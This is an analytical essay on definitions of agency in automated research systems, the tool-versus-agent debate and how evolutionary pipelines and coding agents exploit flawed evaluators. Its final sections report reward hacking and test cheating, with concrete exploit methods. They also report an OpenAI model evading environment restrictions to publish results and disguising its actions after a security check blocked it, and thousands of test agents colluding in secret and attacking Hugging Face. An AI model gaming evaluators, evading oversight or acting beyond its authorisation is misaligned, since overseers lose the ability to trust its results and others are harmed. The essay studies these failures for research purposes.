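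A fixed rule controls the search in AlphaEvolve, whereas the model controls it in AgentDiscover. Demski notes that a search procedure can model which options are likely to do well and use that model to plan the next test. The two systems therefore differ in how they control a process of selection.

Selection can also produce a controller. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling formula by selection, and that formula now helps assign real jobs to machines in Google's data centres.

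Demski offers no formal boundary. He suggests the distinction may apply more to ways of analysing a system than to systems themselves. For example, a chess program selects among possible moves inside its search but controls its side of the actual game.

### Where does the system end?

Every definition so far assumes that it is clear what belongs to the system. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that any measurement of it depends on a frame of reference. They argue that each of the properties earlier researchers considered essential to agency also depends on a frame.

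If a heater started cooling the room instead of warming it, an installed thermostat would carry on as before, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning process as an agent, but usually not the finished policy.

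AlphaEvolve adapts when the score changes, but not when a mathematician's aims change. If the mathematician becomes more interested in symmetrical packings, AlphaEvolve keeps trying to increase the sum of the circles' radii until someone rewrites the evaluator. AlphaEvolve and the mathematician together do adapt to the new aim, so much of the goal-directedness in a research project may come from the people who keep revising the set-up.

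The choice of variables has a similar effect. Kenton and colleagues describe a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If a model includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, their method labels the blueprint as the decision. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the method labels the thermometer as the decision, because someone chose to make it that way. The question of agency is still meaningful, because once people have agreed on the boundary and the variables, an experiment can show whether the system adapts.

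### Four systems compared

The definitions give different verdicts on a single model call, AlphaEvolve, AgentDiscover and The AI Scientist. Orseau and colleagues' calculation needs data on behaviour, so the entries in that column are informed guesses:

| System and boundary | Anthropic: who directs the process? | Kenton: does it adapt to a changed score? | Orseau: agent or device? | Demski: selection or control? |
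|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model call, from prompt to answer | Neither a workflow nor an agent | No, unless the prompt describes the change | Unclear from one answer | Control: one attempt without feedback |
| AlphaEvolve, one run with its database | Code: a workflow | Yes, as a whole | Device for the next parent, agent for the final result | Selection, steered by a fixed rule |
| AgentDiscover, one run with its database | The model: an agent | Yes, if it pursues the score | Probably an agent | Selection, steered by a model |
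| The AI Scientist, from idea to paper | Depends on how much of the sequence is in code | To its own experiments, but not to later reviews | Unclear: its goal is hard to state | Selection among ideas, control over a limited budget |

How to classify a single model call depends largely on what its answer does. The model gets one attempt, which Demski would treat as control, but the program it writes may try millions of packings, which is selection. Anthropic treats the call as a building block for workflows and agents.

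The definitions disagree most clearly about AlphaEvolve. Anthropic's distinction depends on what chooses the next step, and in AlphaEvolve code does. The adaptation test concerns the results of the whole loop, which change with the score. The name "evolutionary coding agent" fits the adaptation test better.

AgentDiscover meets most of the criteria for an agent, but it might follow the written task when the score conflicts with it. The adaptation test would then show that the system has a different goal, not that it lacks one.

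The AI Scientist makes the most decisions of the four, since it chooses a question and writes up the answer, but it is not the clearest case of an agent. None of the definitions treats choosing the research question as extra evidence of agency. If code fixes the order from idea to experiment to paper, that part is a workflow, even though a model chooses the topic. The system can change its plans when an experiment fails, but it could not have adapted to a change in what the workshop reviewers rewarded, because they judged its papers after it had finished.

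### Is there a threshold?

Anthropic's distinction is fairly sharp for each decision, because either code or the model chooses the next step. A whole system can mix the two, as Vesper does. Removing a human checkpoint doesn't change the classification. Schluntz and Zhang write that agents can pause for human feedback, and AlphaEvolve remains a workflow even though nobody approves its candidates.

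The adaptation test also gives a yes or no answer once someone has fixed the boundary and the variables. Formally, any change in behaviour for the right reason is enough, however small or slow, so a system can pass long before a coding agent takes over. For example, a script passes if it builds on the candidates that scored well, but fails if it picks candidates at random regardless of score.

Adding a person to a system doesn't stop it from being an agent under this test. Kenton and colleagues analyse a reinforcement learning system whose actions a human can override, and their method still identifies it as an agent. The system's best policy accounts for the overrides. A research agent that learned which programs its reviewer rejects could adapt in the same way.

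Removing a person from a system can stop it from being an agent. Suppose someone reads the score after each model call and rewrites the prompt. The person and the model together adapt to a new score, but without the person, the model gets the same prompt every time and does not adapt.

Orseau and colleagues' method gives only a probability that a system is an agent, so anyone who wants a threshold has to choose one, such as 90 percent. Removing a reviewer who approves everything would hardly change the system's behaviour, so it would hardly change the probability.

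Selection also becomes more like control as each test takes more time or other resources. If a person needs five minutes to approve each candidate, the system can test fewer of them and has to choose more carefully. Removing this approval step makes testing faster, which moves the system towards selection, although one might expect a system that has just become more autonomous to move towards control.

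Independence from people, which Feng and colleagues' five levels describe, is a separate matter from agency in all these senses.

### Does every optimiser count as an agent?

A script of about ten lines can hill-climb on circle packing. If someone changes the scoring function, the script will settle on a different packing, so it passes the adaptation test. A definition that covers this script, AlphaEvolve and AgentDiscover may be too broad to separate tools from agents.

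Jørgensen and colleagues point out that one can describe anything as an agent by giving it a goal that every action satisfies equally well. Because this description fits any behavior, it can't be used to predict what the system will do. They require an agent to be non-trivial, which excludes the rock because it never changes, but doesn't exclude the ten-line script.

Orseau and colleagues face a similar problem. If they penalise a device explanation for its computing time but let an agent explanation work out the best actions without a penalty, almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest reducing the weight of a goal from $2^{-\ell}$ to $2^{-2\ell}$ to correct for this. With the same lengths as before, a 20-bit goal and a 25-bit rule, the probability of an agent would fall from 97 percent to about 0.003 percent. The correction can prevent simple systems from being classified as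 agents, but the classification may then depend heavily on the size of the penalty.

Another reply is to accept that the definition is broad. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts a version of Kenton and colleagues' definition, called "functional agency", which concerns what a system does rather than whether it has experiences. The paper notes that AI researchers generally set looser conditions for agency than people who study human behaviour do. Kenton and colleagues also contrast their definition with Richard Ngo's much more demanding one, which includes self-awareness and planning, and the ten-line script has neither.

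A test broad enough to count a ten-line script as an agent can still help show what a system is trying to influence. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to remove a recommendation system's incentive to change its users' opinions by having it aim for the clicks predicted by a model of those users. If developers build that model from past clicks, however, the predictions reflect how recommendations changed people's opinions. The system's choices then adapt to this effect, which suggests that it is influencing opinions in pursuit of its goal. In circle packing, the same kind of test could show whether AgentDiscover pursues the score or the written task.

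## Can research be automated by separate services without creating an agent?

Years before AlphaEvolve, people worried about advanced AI were debating whether anyone needed to build an agent. If a set of programs could do research together, with each one only answering questions or finishing a limited task, developers could get the results without creating a system that pursues goals in the world.

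### A tool that reports its answer

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, proposed that advanced AI could be a tool. People had repeatedly asked GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-directed, to assess the institute. The institute expected that someone might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, and wanted to work out beforehand how to give it goals that suit humans. Karnofsky put the chance of disaster from launching such a system above 90 percent, even if a hundred experts had checked the design, because he argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

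His alternative resembles Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Tools and agents can both start by calculating which action $a$ scores highest on some measure $P$, given a set of data $D$:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} P(a \mid D).$$

A tool then reports $a^{*}$, its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions, whereas an agent carries out $a^{*}$. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave the execution out, and Karnofsky thought this separation was possible with nearly all existing software. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves scoring the options before acting.

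AlphaEvolve was a tool in this sense when it worked on scheduling for Google's data centres. It reported a formula, which engineers tested and installed. But within its own loop, AlphaEvolve runs thousands of candidate programs without showing them to anyone first, so whether it "only reports" depends on whether those runs count as actions.

Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites itself, and thought such a program would have to be an agent. Karnofsky replied that a self-improvement process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. Others pointed out that a tool might need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. Karnofsky's tool would work with the data it had and report what else to collect and why. Once experience showed that the tool's proposals were sound, people could drop some of the review steps, one field at a time, though each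 dropped step would make the tool a little more like an agent.

The last objection was that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. Karnofsky thought anyone that reckless would also ignore theories about safe goals, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

### When a report is also an action

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023), a forum discussion looking back at the debate, summarizes his reply in a few points, including that tool AI is hard to build and that it is not obvious that AGI will be a tool.

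Much of the difficulty is in reporting the results. A chess program can recommend a move, but the full reason is a tree of positions far too large for anyone to read. The program has to select what to show, which requires some measure of a good explanation. If it judges explanations by how well things turn out afterwards, it is scoring its own words by their effect on the reader, and misleading words may score well.

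Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, has a partial solution. Suppose that a client follows advice $a$ with probability $p(a)$, and that following it produces a benefit $V(a)$, while ignoring it produces nothing. Developers could train an adviser to maximise either of two quantities:

$$\text{expected result: } p(a)\,V(a), \qquad \text{result if the client follows the advice: } V(a).$$

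An engineer wants to cut a data centre's electricity use. One plan would save 10 percent, but it looks strange, and the engineer has only a 0.3 chance of accepting it. A more familiar plan would save 6 percent and has a 0.9 chance of acceptance. An adviser trained on expected results prefers the familiar plan, because its expected saving is 5.4 percent, compared with 3 percent for the strange one. The adviser could do better by playing down the strange plan's risks until its chance of acceptance rose to 0.9, which would raise its expected saving to 9 percent. An adviser trained on $V(a)$ recommends the strange plan and gains nothing by persuading anyone.

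Drexler's solution removes one incentive to manipulate, but he expects another to arise because developers competing for users may train their systems to give appealing advice. The solution also doesn't help a client who cannot judge whether the adviser's estimate of $V(a)$ is right. Anyone can check a circle packing with a short program, but an expert can need days to judge a research paper.

Ordinary software also gives some support to Yudkowsky's doubt that AGI will be a tool. Programmers leave out human input where it is slow or adds little. Map and search programs show people their answers because people want to see them, but Borg assigns jobs to machines without human approval, and a trading program that waited for approval would miss the trade.

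### Research as a collection of services

Drexler, who wrote his report at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, moved the question from the single program to the whole process of research. Earlier writers had imagined an AGI that improves itself and so becomes better at improving itself. He argued that AI research could speed up in the same way with no such system. His argument starts from an assumption that most people who expect AGI already accept:

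1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up every human task, a bit at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that nobody has automated yet are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore make it possible to automate and speed up every part of AI research.

Separate services can perform the different tasks in research, so no single system has to do all the work. Drexler observes that these tasks, such as designing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for network architectures and designing chips, are loosely connected, and that none of them requires competence at everything. He uses "service" to mean a task performed for a client, which can be a person or another program. A service typically delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time.

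Developing a new service is also a task, so another service can do it. A collection that includes this service can extend itself to any job someone requests. Drexler calls such a collection "comprehensive AI services" and considers it as general as an AGI, although no single part of it is. It can also build agents for particular jobs, but the research process does not need agents as components.

He gives two reasons why powerful services need not be dangerous. First, learning and performing are separate in software, so developers can train a system, freeze it and test the frozen version before release. Second, training a system harder on a limited task narrows what it does. A translation service may need deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but if developers reward both quality and efficiency, training penalises any computation not used for the translation. He concludes that optimised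 components will have no spare computation for planning world domination.

People keep a place in this scheme, though much of it is outside the loop. Drexler distinguishes three kinds of involvement, which have counterparts in current systems:

| Involvement | What a person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Acts inside the research loop, and may slow it down | Approving each candidate before it runs |
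| Guidance | Sets objectives and assesses results | Rewriting AlphaEvolve's evaluator between runs |
| Monitoring | Watches information flows, resources and new capabilities, and steps in when necessary | Watching CORAL's dashboard, with the power to stop the run |

He regards human participation as optional in basic research on algorithms and training methods. People can guide and monitor the research loop without slowing it, because it does not wait for them. Over time he expects people to move from technical work to describing tasks and evaluating performance. Building applications needs much closer human guidance, because applications affect the world directly and developers have to find out what users want. He also sees little pressure to hand over strategic decisions, where speed matters less and people can weigh a system's advice.

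Basic research is less securely separated from the world than this suggests, because somebody has to build and maintain the barriers. Research on training methods means using real computers to run code that another program has just written. Even AgentDiscover's closed workspace has a network connection.

### Do agents do better research?

The writer Gwern Branwen disagreed with Karnofsky and Drexler, who both assumed that leaving out the agent would lose little. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* quotes his prediction that tools which only compute and support humans will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than agents that act on their own and learn how to learn. He argues that "all problems are reinforcement-learning problems", because doing well at anything involves deciding what to try next and learning from the outcome. An agent can choose its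 data, its experiments and where to use its computation, while a tool has to work with what it is given.

Choosing each experiment based on earlier results can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a training method works up to some setting and fails above it, and the boundary lies somewhere among 1,024 settings. A system that chooses its experiments can halve the remaining range each time and find the boundary in ten experiments. A system that receives results in random order needs about 680 on average, because it has to wait until it has results for the settings on both sides of the boundary.

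But ten lines of ordinary code can do the halving. The example shows that adaptive choice is valuable, but not that a language model has to make the choices or that one system has to make all of them. Gupta and colleagues' allocator, which stops weak runs early, is also fixed code. Drexler's account includes components that direct resources to productive work, and he argues that central development can learn faster than an individual agent. For example, a company that develops self-driving cars can pool the experience of its whole fleet, perhaps millions of miles a day, and send every car the improved software.

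A related objection is that separate services may be replaced by a single system trained on the whole task. This has happened in image recognition and language processing, where single networks replaced systems that engineers had assembled from separate stages. Divided systems tend to come first because they work with less data and computing power, and then are replaced as both become cheaper. Boundaries that people can understand may be a particular handicap, since the most efficient way to divide a task or pass information between its parts may make no sense to people.

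Drexler replies that a general capability covers many different tasks, each with its own inputs and outputs, and that developers can best build it by combining focused abilities. Language models have turned out to be more general than this suggests. In AlphaEvolve, the same Gemini models worked on both matrix multiplication and job scheduling. But Drexler defines services by what they do and leaves open how developers build them, so one model can provide many services. Current research systems combine the two approaches by running a general model inside a harness of separate programs.

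### Putting the pieces together

Even if separate services work well, someone can connect them. For example, one service might think for an hour and return a plan, and a second might carry out the plan's next step. Each has a limited job, but if a short script passes the results back to the planner and starts again, the pair can spend months pursuing a goal, such as setting as many packing records as possible. The plan might include buying more computing power or getting around a website's limit on submissions, because those steps help with the goal.

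With separate services, the plan passes from one program to another in a form people can read, so a person or a checking program could inspect it on the way. This is an advantage over a system whose plans exist only inside a neural network, but it depends on somebody adding the check and keeping it, even though the two programs would run faster without it.

Drexler concedes much of this. He writes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents" (CAI stands for comprehensive AI), and he expects someone to build an AGI unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that powerful services will exist first and help defend against it, which depends on the services arriving some time before the agent. He argues that an AGI would require conceptual breakthroughs that services do not, but if connecting a planner to an executor is enough to create one, it could follow the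 services very quickly.

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Veedrac, describes how a loop could arise without anyone planning to build one. It imagines a careful developer who has read the arguments about AI risk and built a model that only predicts text, with deliberate gaps in its abilities. A user asks the model how to achieve something ambitious. A very effective answer might be a program that calls the model repeatedly and carries out whatever it returns. If the user runs that program, they start an agent, even though the model only answered one question. On this view, the danger comes from the search for highly effective answers, and an agent is one form such an answer can take.

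A reader commenting on *Optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* complains that the essay presents an intuition as if it were an argument. The reader also says that, under any reasonable definition of the terms, it is false that agency is "orthogonal to optimization power", meaning independent of how strongly a system can steer towards an outcome. This second objection has some merit, because a loop that acts on the results of its own actions can achieve things that a single answer cannot, so agency adds to a system's power.

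A program that keeps calling a language model once seemed the strange step in the story, but such programs are now routine, and Sander's script is one. It is still uncertain whether a model that only answers questions would propose such a program unasked, and whether the plans it then produced would be harmful. The story also depends on a user who runs the code without understanding it.

In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a design that tries to keep agency out of the model from the start. It has two parts, one that generates theories to explain the available data and one that uses those theories to answer questions. Both estimate the uncertainty of their outputs. Bengio's team would train the system to explain the world rather than to imitate or please people, because they think a model can acquire goals from either kind of training. Researchers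 could use it to work out which explanations fit their results. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm, so that a program could block the action if the probability was too high. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, that year to pursue this approach.

Such a system could be put in an agent loop as easily as any other. A user could ask which action is most likely to produce a certain result, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. The loop would pursue the user's goal even if the model had no goals of its own. An honest model could still make the loop safer, because it would estimate the harm truthfully if asked, whereas a model with its own goals might not.

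### Goals that belong to no single part

Drexler himself warns that coupled services might develop "emergent, unintended, and potentially risky agent-like behaviors", and calls for more research on when this happens. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, lists seven factors that make groups of AI systems risky. One is emergent agency, in which a group could develop abilities or goals that none of its members has.

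*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, suggests that AGI might first appear in a network of more limited agents that pass tasks to one another according to their skills. This network resembles Drexler's collection of services, but the paper treats it as a source of danger because most safety research examines one model at a time and could miss it. The paper proposes having the agents deal with one another inside controlled markets, with audits, reputation records and human oversight.

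Drexler thinks avoiding bad behaviour in a system of stable parts will be easier than controlling an AGI that rewrites itself. Developers can watch which services call which others. If a system that organises food production starts to use services for synthesising nerve poisons, a monitor can raise an alarm without understanding how any of the services works. Developers can also have independent systems check one another's proposals. Both measures assume that one organisation can see the traffic between services, which is more plausible inside a company than on the open internet.

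Research systems provide little direct evidence either way. CORAL's four agents benefited from sharing their work, but this shows a group ability rather than a new goal, because people had given all four the same score to improve. In a more informative experiment, researchers would give each service a different task, then use the method of Jørgensen and colleagues to test whether a common goal predicts the group's behaviour better than the separate tasks do.

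### The arguments after AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve comes close to the automation Drexler described. His 2019 examples included programs that search for better network designs, and he expected that people would have to define what such programs search through for some time. AlphaEvolve's users still do this when they mark the code that may change and write the evaluator. Within those limits, it found the faster kernel for training Gemini, its own underlying model. An AI system helped improve AI development without rewriting itself or using a coding agent, and engineers were still involved between each improvement and the next version.

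This does not prove that services can cover the rest of AI research. A program can measure a kernel's speed, but the two research questions that Kirgis and colleagues gave to agents had no such score, and the agents failed at deciding when to abandon an idea and what a result meant. If such judgments depend on the whole history of a project, dividing them among separate services may make them worse. However, the agents in that study had access to the whole project and still failed.

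Gwern's prediction also looks good. By 2023, one commenter in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* credited Karnofsky with foreseeing useful AI that only generates answers. But the commenter thought Gwern was winning, because developers were turning such systems into agents as fast as they could to make money. CORAL and AgentDiscover have since given agents control of the search to improve scores, often successfully.

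Their choice shows what developers expect to work well, but it doesn't show that separate services would have done worse. Vesper, for example, beat OpenEvolve while still using a fixed rule to choose which programs to build on.

Another commenter in the 2023 discussion noticed that getting a language-model agent to do what the user wants seemed, with some caveats, about as hard as saying it in plain English. Earlier writers had imagined an agent that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room to make sure it is full. Chatbots in 2023 already understood such requests better than that. Karnofsky argued for tools partly because agents that maximise one quantity regardless of the harm would be dangerous. His argument is therefore weaker for agents built on language models, at least at the level of ability they had then. The same commenter still considered deception and power-seeking valid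 concerns.

Gwern and Drexler can also both be right, because they mean different things by an agent. Gwern counts any system that chooses its own actions and learns from them. Drexler considers agents that rewrite themselves and pursue open-ended goals unnecessary, but his services explicitly include stable agents for particular tasks. AgentDiscover's search agent chooses its own experiments, which fits Gwern's prediction, but it works on one problem within one budget, as a service would.

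Evidence against Drexler would have to show that limiting an agent's goals or lifespan makes its research worse. AgentDiscover provides weak evidence that limiting lifespan may improve research, since starting fresh sessions seemed to help stalled searches.

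## Do fixed pipelines and agents fail in different ways?

Suppose the evaluator for packing 26 circles into a unit square adds up the radii but does not check for overlaps. A program can then give every circle a radius of 0.5, stack them in the middle of the square and score 13, about five times the real record. Getting a high score without solving the intended problem is called evaluator exploitation, or reward hacking.

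Fixed pipelines and agents both depend on an evaluator, so both can fail in this way. An agent may also remember what it learned about the evaluator, work with other agents, and act outside the program it submits.

### Loopholes in fixed pipelines

No agent controls AlphaEvolve's search, yet Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in their experiments. Instead of solving a problem, the system sometimes found a loophole in the way they had set it up. One cause was a condition that had to hold everywhere but that the evaluator tested only at selected points. For example, a task might ask for a function that is never negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator might test it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

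$$f(x) = 0.1 - \sin^2(10\pi x)$$

equals 0.1 at every tested point but falls to −0.9 halfway between them. Testing more points makes such a function harder to find without ruling it out.

Some set-ups also relied on a cheap language model, whose unreliable answers gave the search another loophole. Even an evaluator without a bug can reward the wrong thing. Georgiev and colleagues found that the search sometimes drifted towards trivial solutions, and they had to design evaluators that avoided this.

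Two systems from Sakana AI had similar trouble earlier. In 2024, when experiments ran over their time limit, the first version of The AI Scientist sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In February 2025 the company announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolves faster code for graphics processors. Outside programmers soon showed that some of the reported gains were false, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a way around the correctness check. Both systems used models that are now old, but the weaknesses were in the code around the models.

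The same kind of weakness still appears with newer models. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports two exploits from one project that used OpenEvolve. The programs chose which parts of a text a language model would keep in its limited working memory. The evaluator accepted each program's list without checking that its length matched the memory limit. OpenEvolve also let the model edit code outside the marked block, and its standard prompt did not mention the markers. After the first exploit, the team added the missing check, corrected the programs and tested them again. In another run, the search dropped a program from round 1,073 that had earned its score without an exploit, and a program from round 1,264 got its score through one. The team reported the earlier program.

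A pipeline can find a loophole by accident because it tries so many programs. If each candidate has an independent chance $p$ of containing an exploit, the chance that a run of $N$ candidates produces at least one is

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.001$, this is 63 percent after 1,000 candidates and 95 percent after 3,000.

The search rule can then spread the exploit. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that a single exploit with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents. Vesper's rule, for example, draws the parent from the top fifth of an island's programs with probability 0.7. On an island of 50 programs, if the draw within each group is even, each of the top ten has a 7 percent chance of being the next parent, and each of the other forty has a 0.75 percent chance. An exploit in the top ten is about nine times as likely to be chosen as a program outside it. Once the exploit's descendants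 fill the top ten, 70 percent of new candidates start from an exploit.

Vesper's optional check for cheating is meant to break this chain by keeping rejected programs out of the pool of parents.

### Faults in the evaluators that AgentDiscover used

Farahbakhsh and colleagues took most of their evaluators from earlier studies and found that several could be fooled. They describe three kinds of fault:

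| Fault | Task | Score with the fault | Best honest score | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator does not check that the output is a valid solution | Reordering a table | 0.994 | 0.737 | Check the output against the original task data |
| The candidate can affect its own scoring | Cleaning a noisy signal | 200 million | 0.795 | Compute the score in a separate process that the candidate never enters |
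| Private data leaks to the candidate or the agent | Balancing work between processors | 0.201 | 0.153 | Give candidates only public data, and hide what they print from the agent |

The table task is meant to reduce computation when a language model reads a table row by row. The model can reuse earlier work if a row begins with the same text as the previous one, so an order that puts similar rows together scores higher. The evaluator did not check that the output still contained the original rows, so a candidate that threw the table away could get a nearly perfect score.

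On the signal task, the candidate ran in the same process as the code that scored it, so it could change how that code worked or report a score of its own. The evaluator also did not check the output's length, and an answer far too short to be a solution scored 0.9259.

In the processor task, a program must predict which arrangement will suit the next batch of work. The evaluator has a recording of that batch, which must stay hidden because a program that can read it doesn't need to predict anything. The agent could not open the recording from its own workspace, but the programs it submitted ran where they could. Programs that read it raised one measure of balance from 0.25 to 0.44, and a filter that searched the code for forbidden words did not stop them.

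The agent also found a slower way to raise its score. The evaluator used the same recordings every time and returned whatever a candidate printed. Some candidates printed the data they received, and later candidates had the answers written into their code. In the strongest run, this raised the score from 0.153 to 0.201.

According to the appendix, the agent found both of these routes. The short answer on the signal task probably also came from the search, because AgentDiscover's own result under the original evaluator is the same 0.9259. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute the scores of 0.994 and 200 million only to "a candidate", without saying who wrote it. Those two scores show that the evaluators could be exploited, but not that an agent exploited them during a search.

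### Did agents exploit the signal task more than pipelines?

Earlier studies had used the faulty signal evaluator to compare several systems. Farahbakhsh and colleagues report scores from before and after they corrected it, all with Claude Opus 4.6:

| System | Original evaluator | Corrected evaluator | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | 0.642 | 0.729 | +0.087 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.817 | 0.764 | −0.054 |
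| EvoX | 0.731 | 0.729 | −0.002 |
| CORAL | 0.823 | 0.779 | −0.044 |
| AgentDiscover | 0.926 | 0.795 | −0.131 |

The score changes don't clearly show that agents had exploited the evaluator more than pipelines had. Both agent systems lost points, but ShinkaEvolve, a pipeline, lost more than CORAL did. The original scores of the first four systems are averages over four runs from the study by Qu and colleagues, while the corrected scores come from single new runs. OpenEvolve's score rose by 0.087 even though the evaluator had become stricter, so chance variation between runs could easily explain the losses of ShinkaEvolve and CORAL. Only AgentDiscover's score fell by clearly more than 0.087.

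The corrected evaluator still rewards smooth output so strongly that the true clean signal, a perfect answer, scores only 0.727, lower than all five systems. A fixed search rule and an agent will both follow a bad measure if nothing else guides them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the formula so that their results would remain comparable with earlier ones.

### Cheating by coding agents

Cheating can also make it hard to say how capable a model is. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. It detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The result depended on what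 METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a success credits the model with a task it did not do, but counting it as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have managed the task without cheating. Leaving out these attempts removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

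METR also believes that the wording of the prompts and tasks can change how often a model cheats, so the measured rate depends partly on the test. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

Other tests have found the same behaviour in many models. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where cheating was easy. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly in some cases. A language model judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) used an environment protected against exploits, but nearly every model still attempted them, on many different problems. Some models recognised that they were being tested and continued anyway.

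None of this shows that agents cheat more than fixed pipelines, because these studies tested only agents.

### What would a fair comparison need?

A fair comparison would use the same model, evaluator and budget, and change only whether an agent or a fixed rule controls the search. The comparison of Vesper with OpenEvolve comes close, but a fixed rule picks the parents in both systems. Ishibashi and colleagues report that more capable models exploited the evaluator more often.

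Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, varied the search rule around several coding agents. Their 30 tasks range from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system kernel. The agent can see tests of each feature but not a second set of tests that combine the same features. If it passes a share $s_{\text{val}}$ of the visible tests and a share $s_{\text{test}}$ of the hidden ones, the gap is

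$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}.$$

A database program that passes 98 percent of the visible tests and 53 percent of the hidden ones would have a gap of 45 percentage points.

One search rule always built on the latest version of the program. Another did the same but kept the best version as its result, and a third could branch from the highest-scoring version so far. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points under all three. The gap was largest for Codex when the rule kept the best version, and for OpenCode, an open-source agent, when the search could branch. No rule was reliably safer than the others, and longer searches did not remove the gap. Under all three rules, however, fixed code decided which version the agent worked on next.

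Zhao and colleagues found that more capable models had smaller gaps, which seems to contradict Ishibashi and colleagues, but the two studies measure different things. A large gap can come from a trick, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" in one run that had memorised the test inputs. It can also come from genuine mistakes, when features work separately but fail together. A stronger model may make fewer of these mistakes and still be better at finding loopholes.

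None of these studies reports exploitation rates for both a fixed search rule and agent control with the same model and evaluator. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) provides a method for measuring them. It checks each program with two evaluators, a leaky one that supplies the reward and a strict one that training never uses. The share of programs that pass the leaky evaluator but fail the strict one estimates how common exploits are. Researchers could use the same pair of evaluators with both OpenEvolve and AgentDiscover.

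They would have to report the rate per run as well as per candidate. In the earlier example, a pipeline with 1,000 candidates had a 63 percent chance of at least one exploit. CORAL's single agent submitted only 56 candidates on the kernel task. An agent submitting that many would have the same chance if each candidate were about 18 times as likely to be an exploit. A pipeline could therefore have a lower exploit rate per candidate and be just as likely to end with a false result.

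### Two incidents in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI involved agents that worked for a long time towards a measurable goal, and both show failures that a score alone would not reveal. Neither incident involved AgentDiscover or a similar discovery system.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. In an internal test, OpenAI gave the model the task from a public contest, which was to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to share its results only inside the company, but the model followed the contest's instructions to publish them. It spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its environment, where earlier models had given up, and then posted the result publicly.

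The model failed by acting outside its task, not by exploiting the evaluator, since the improvement it had found was real. OpenAI quickly closed the post but could not fully undo the action, because other entrants had already seen the method. Several later records cite it.

In another case, the same model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the evaluation's servers. When a security check blocked it, it disguised its actions and continued. OpenAI paused access to the model, then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. OpenAI has since restored limited access.

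The larger incident happened in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined it for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they have to break into programs through a specified weakness. OpenAI had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks.

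The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many about ways to cheat. They could already produce the answers the test asked for. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read the record of their actions to check how they had obtained those answers, and much of their work went into fooling that check.

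About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, and cared less about stealing answers. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help other agents.

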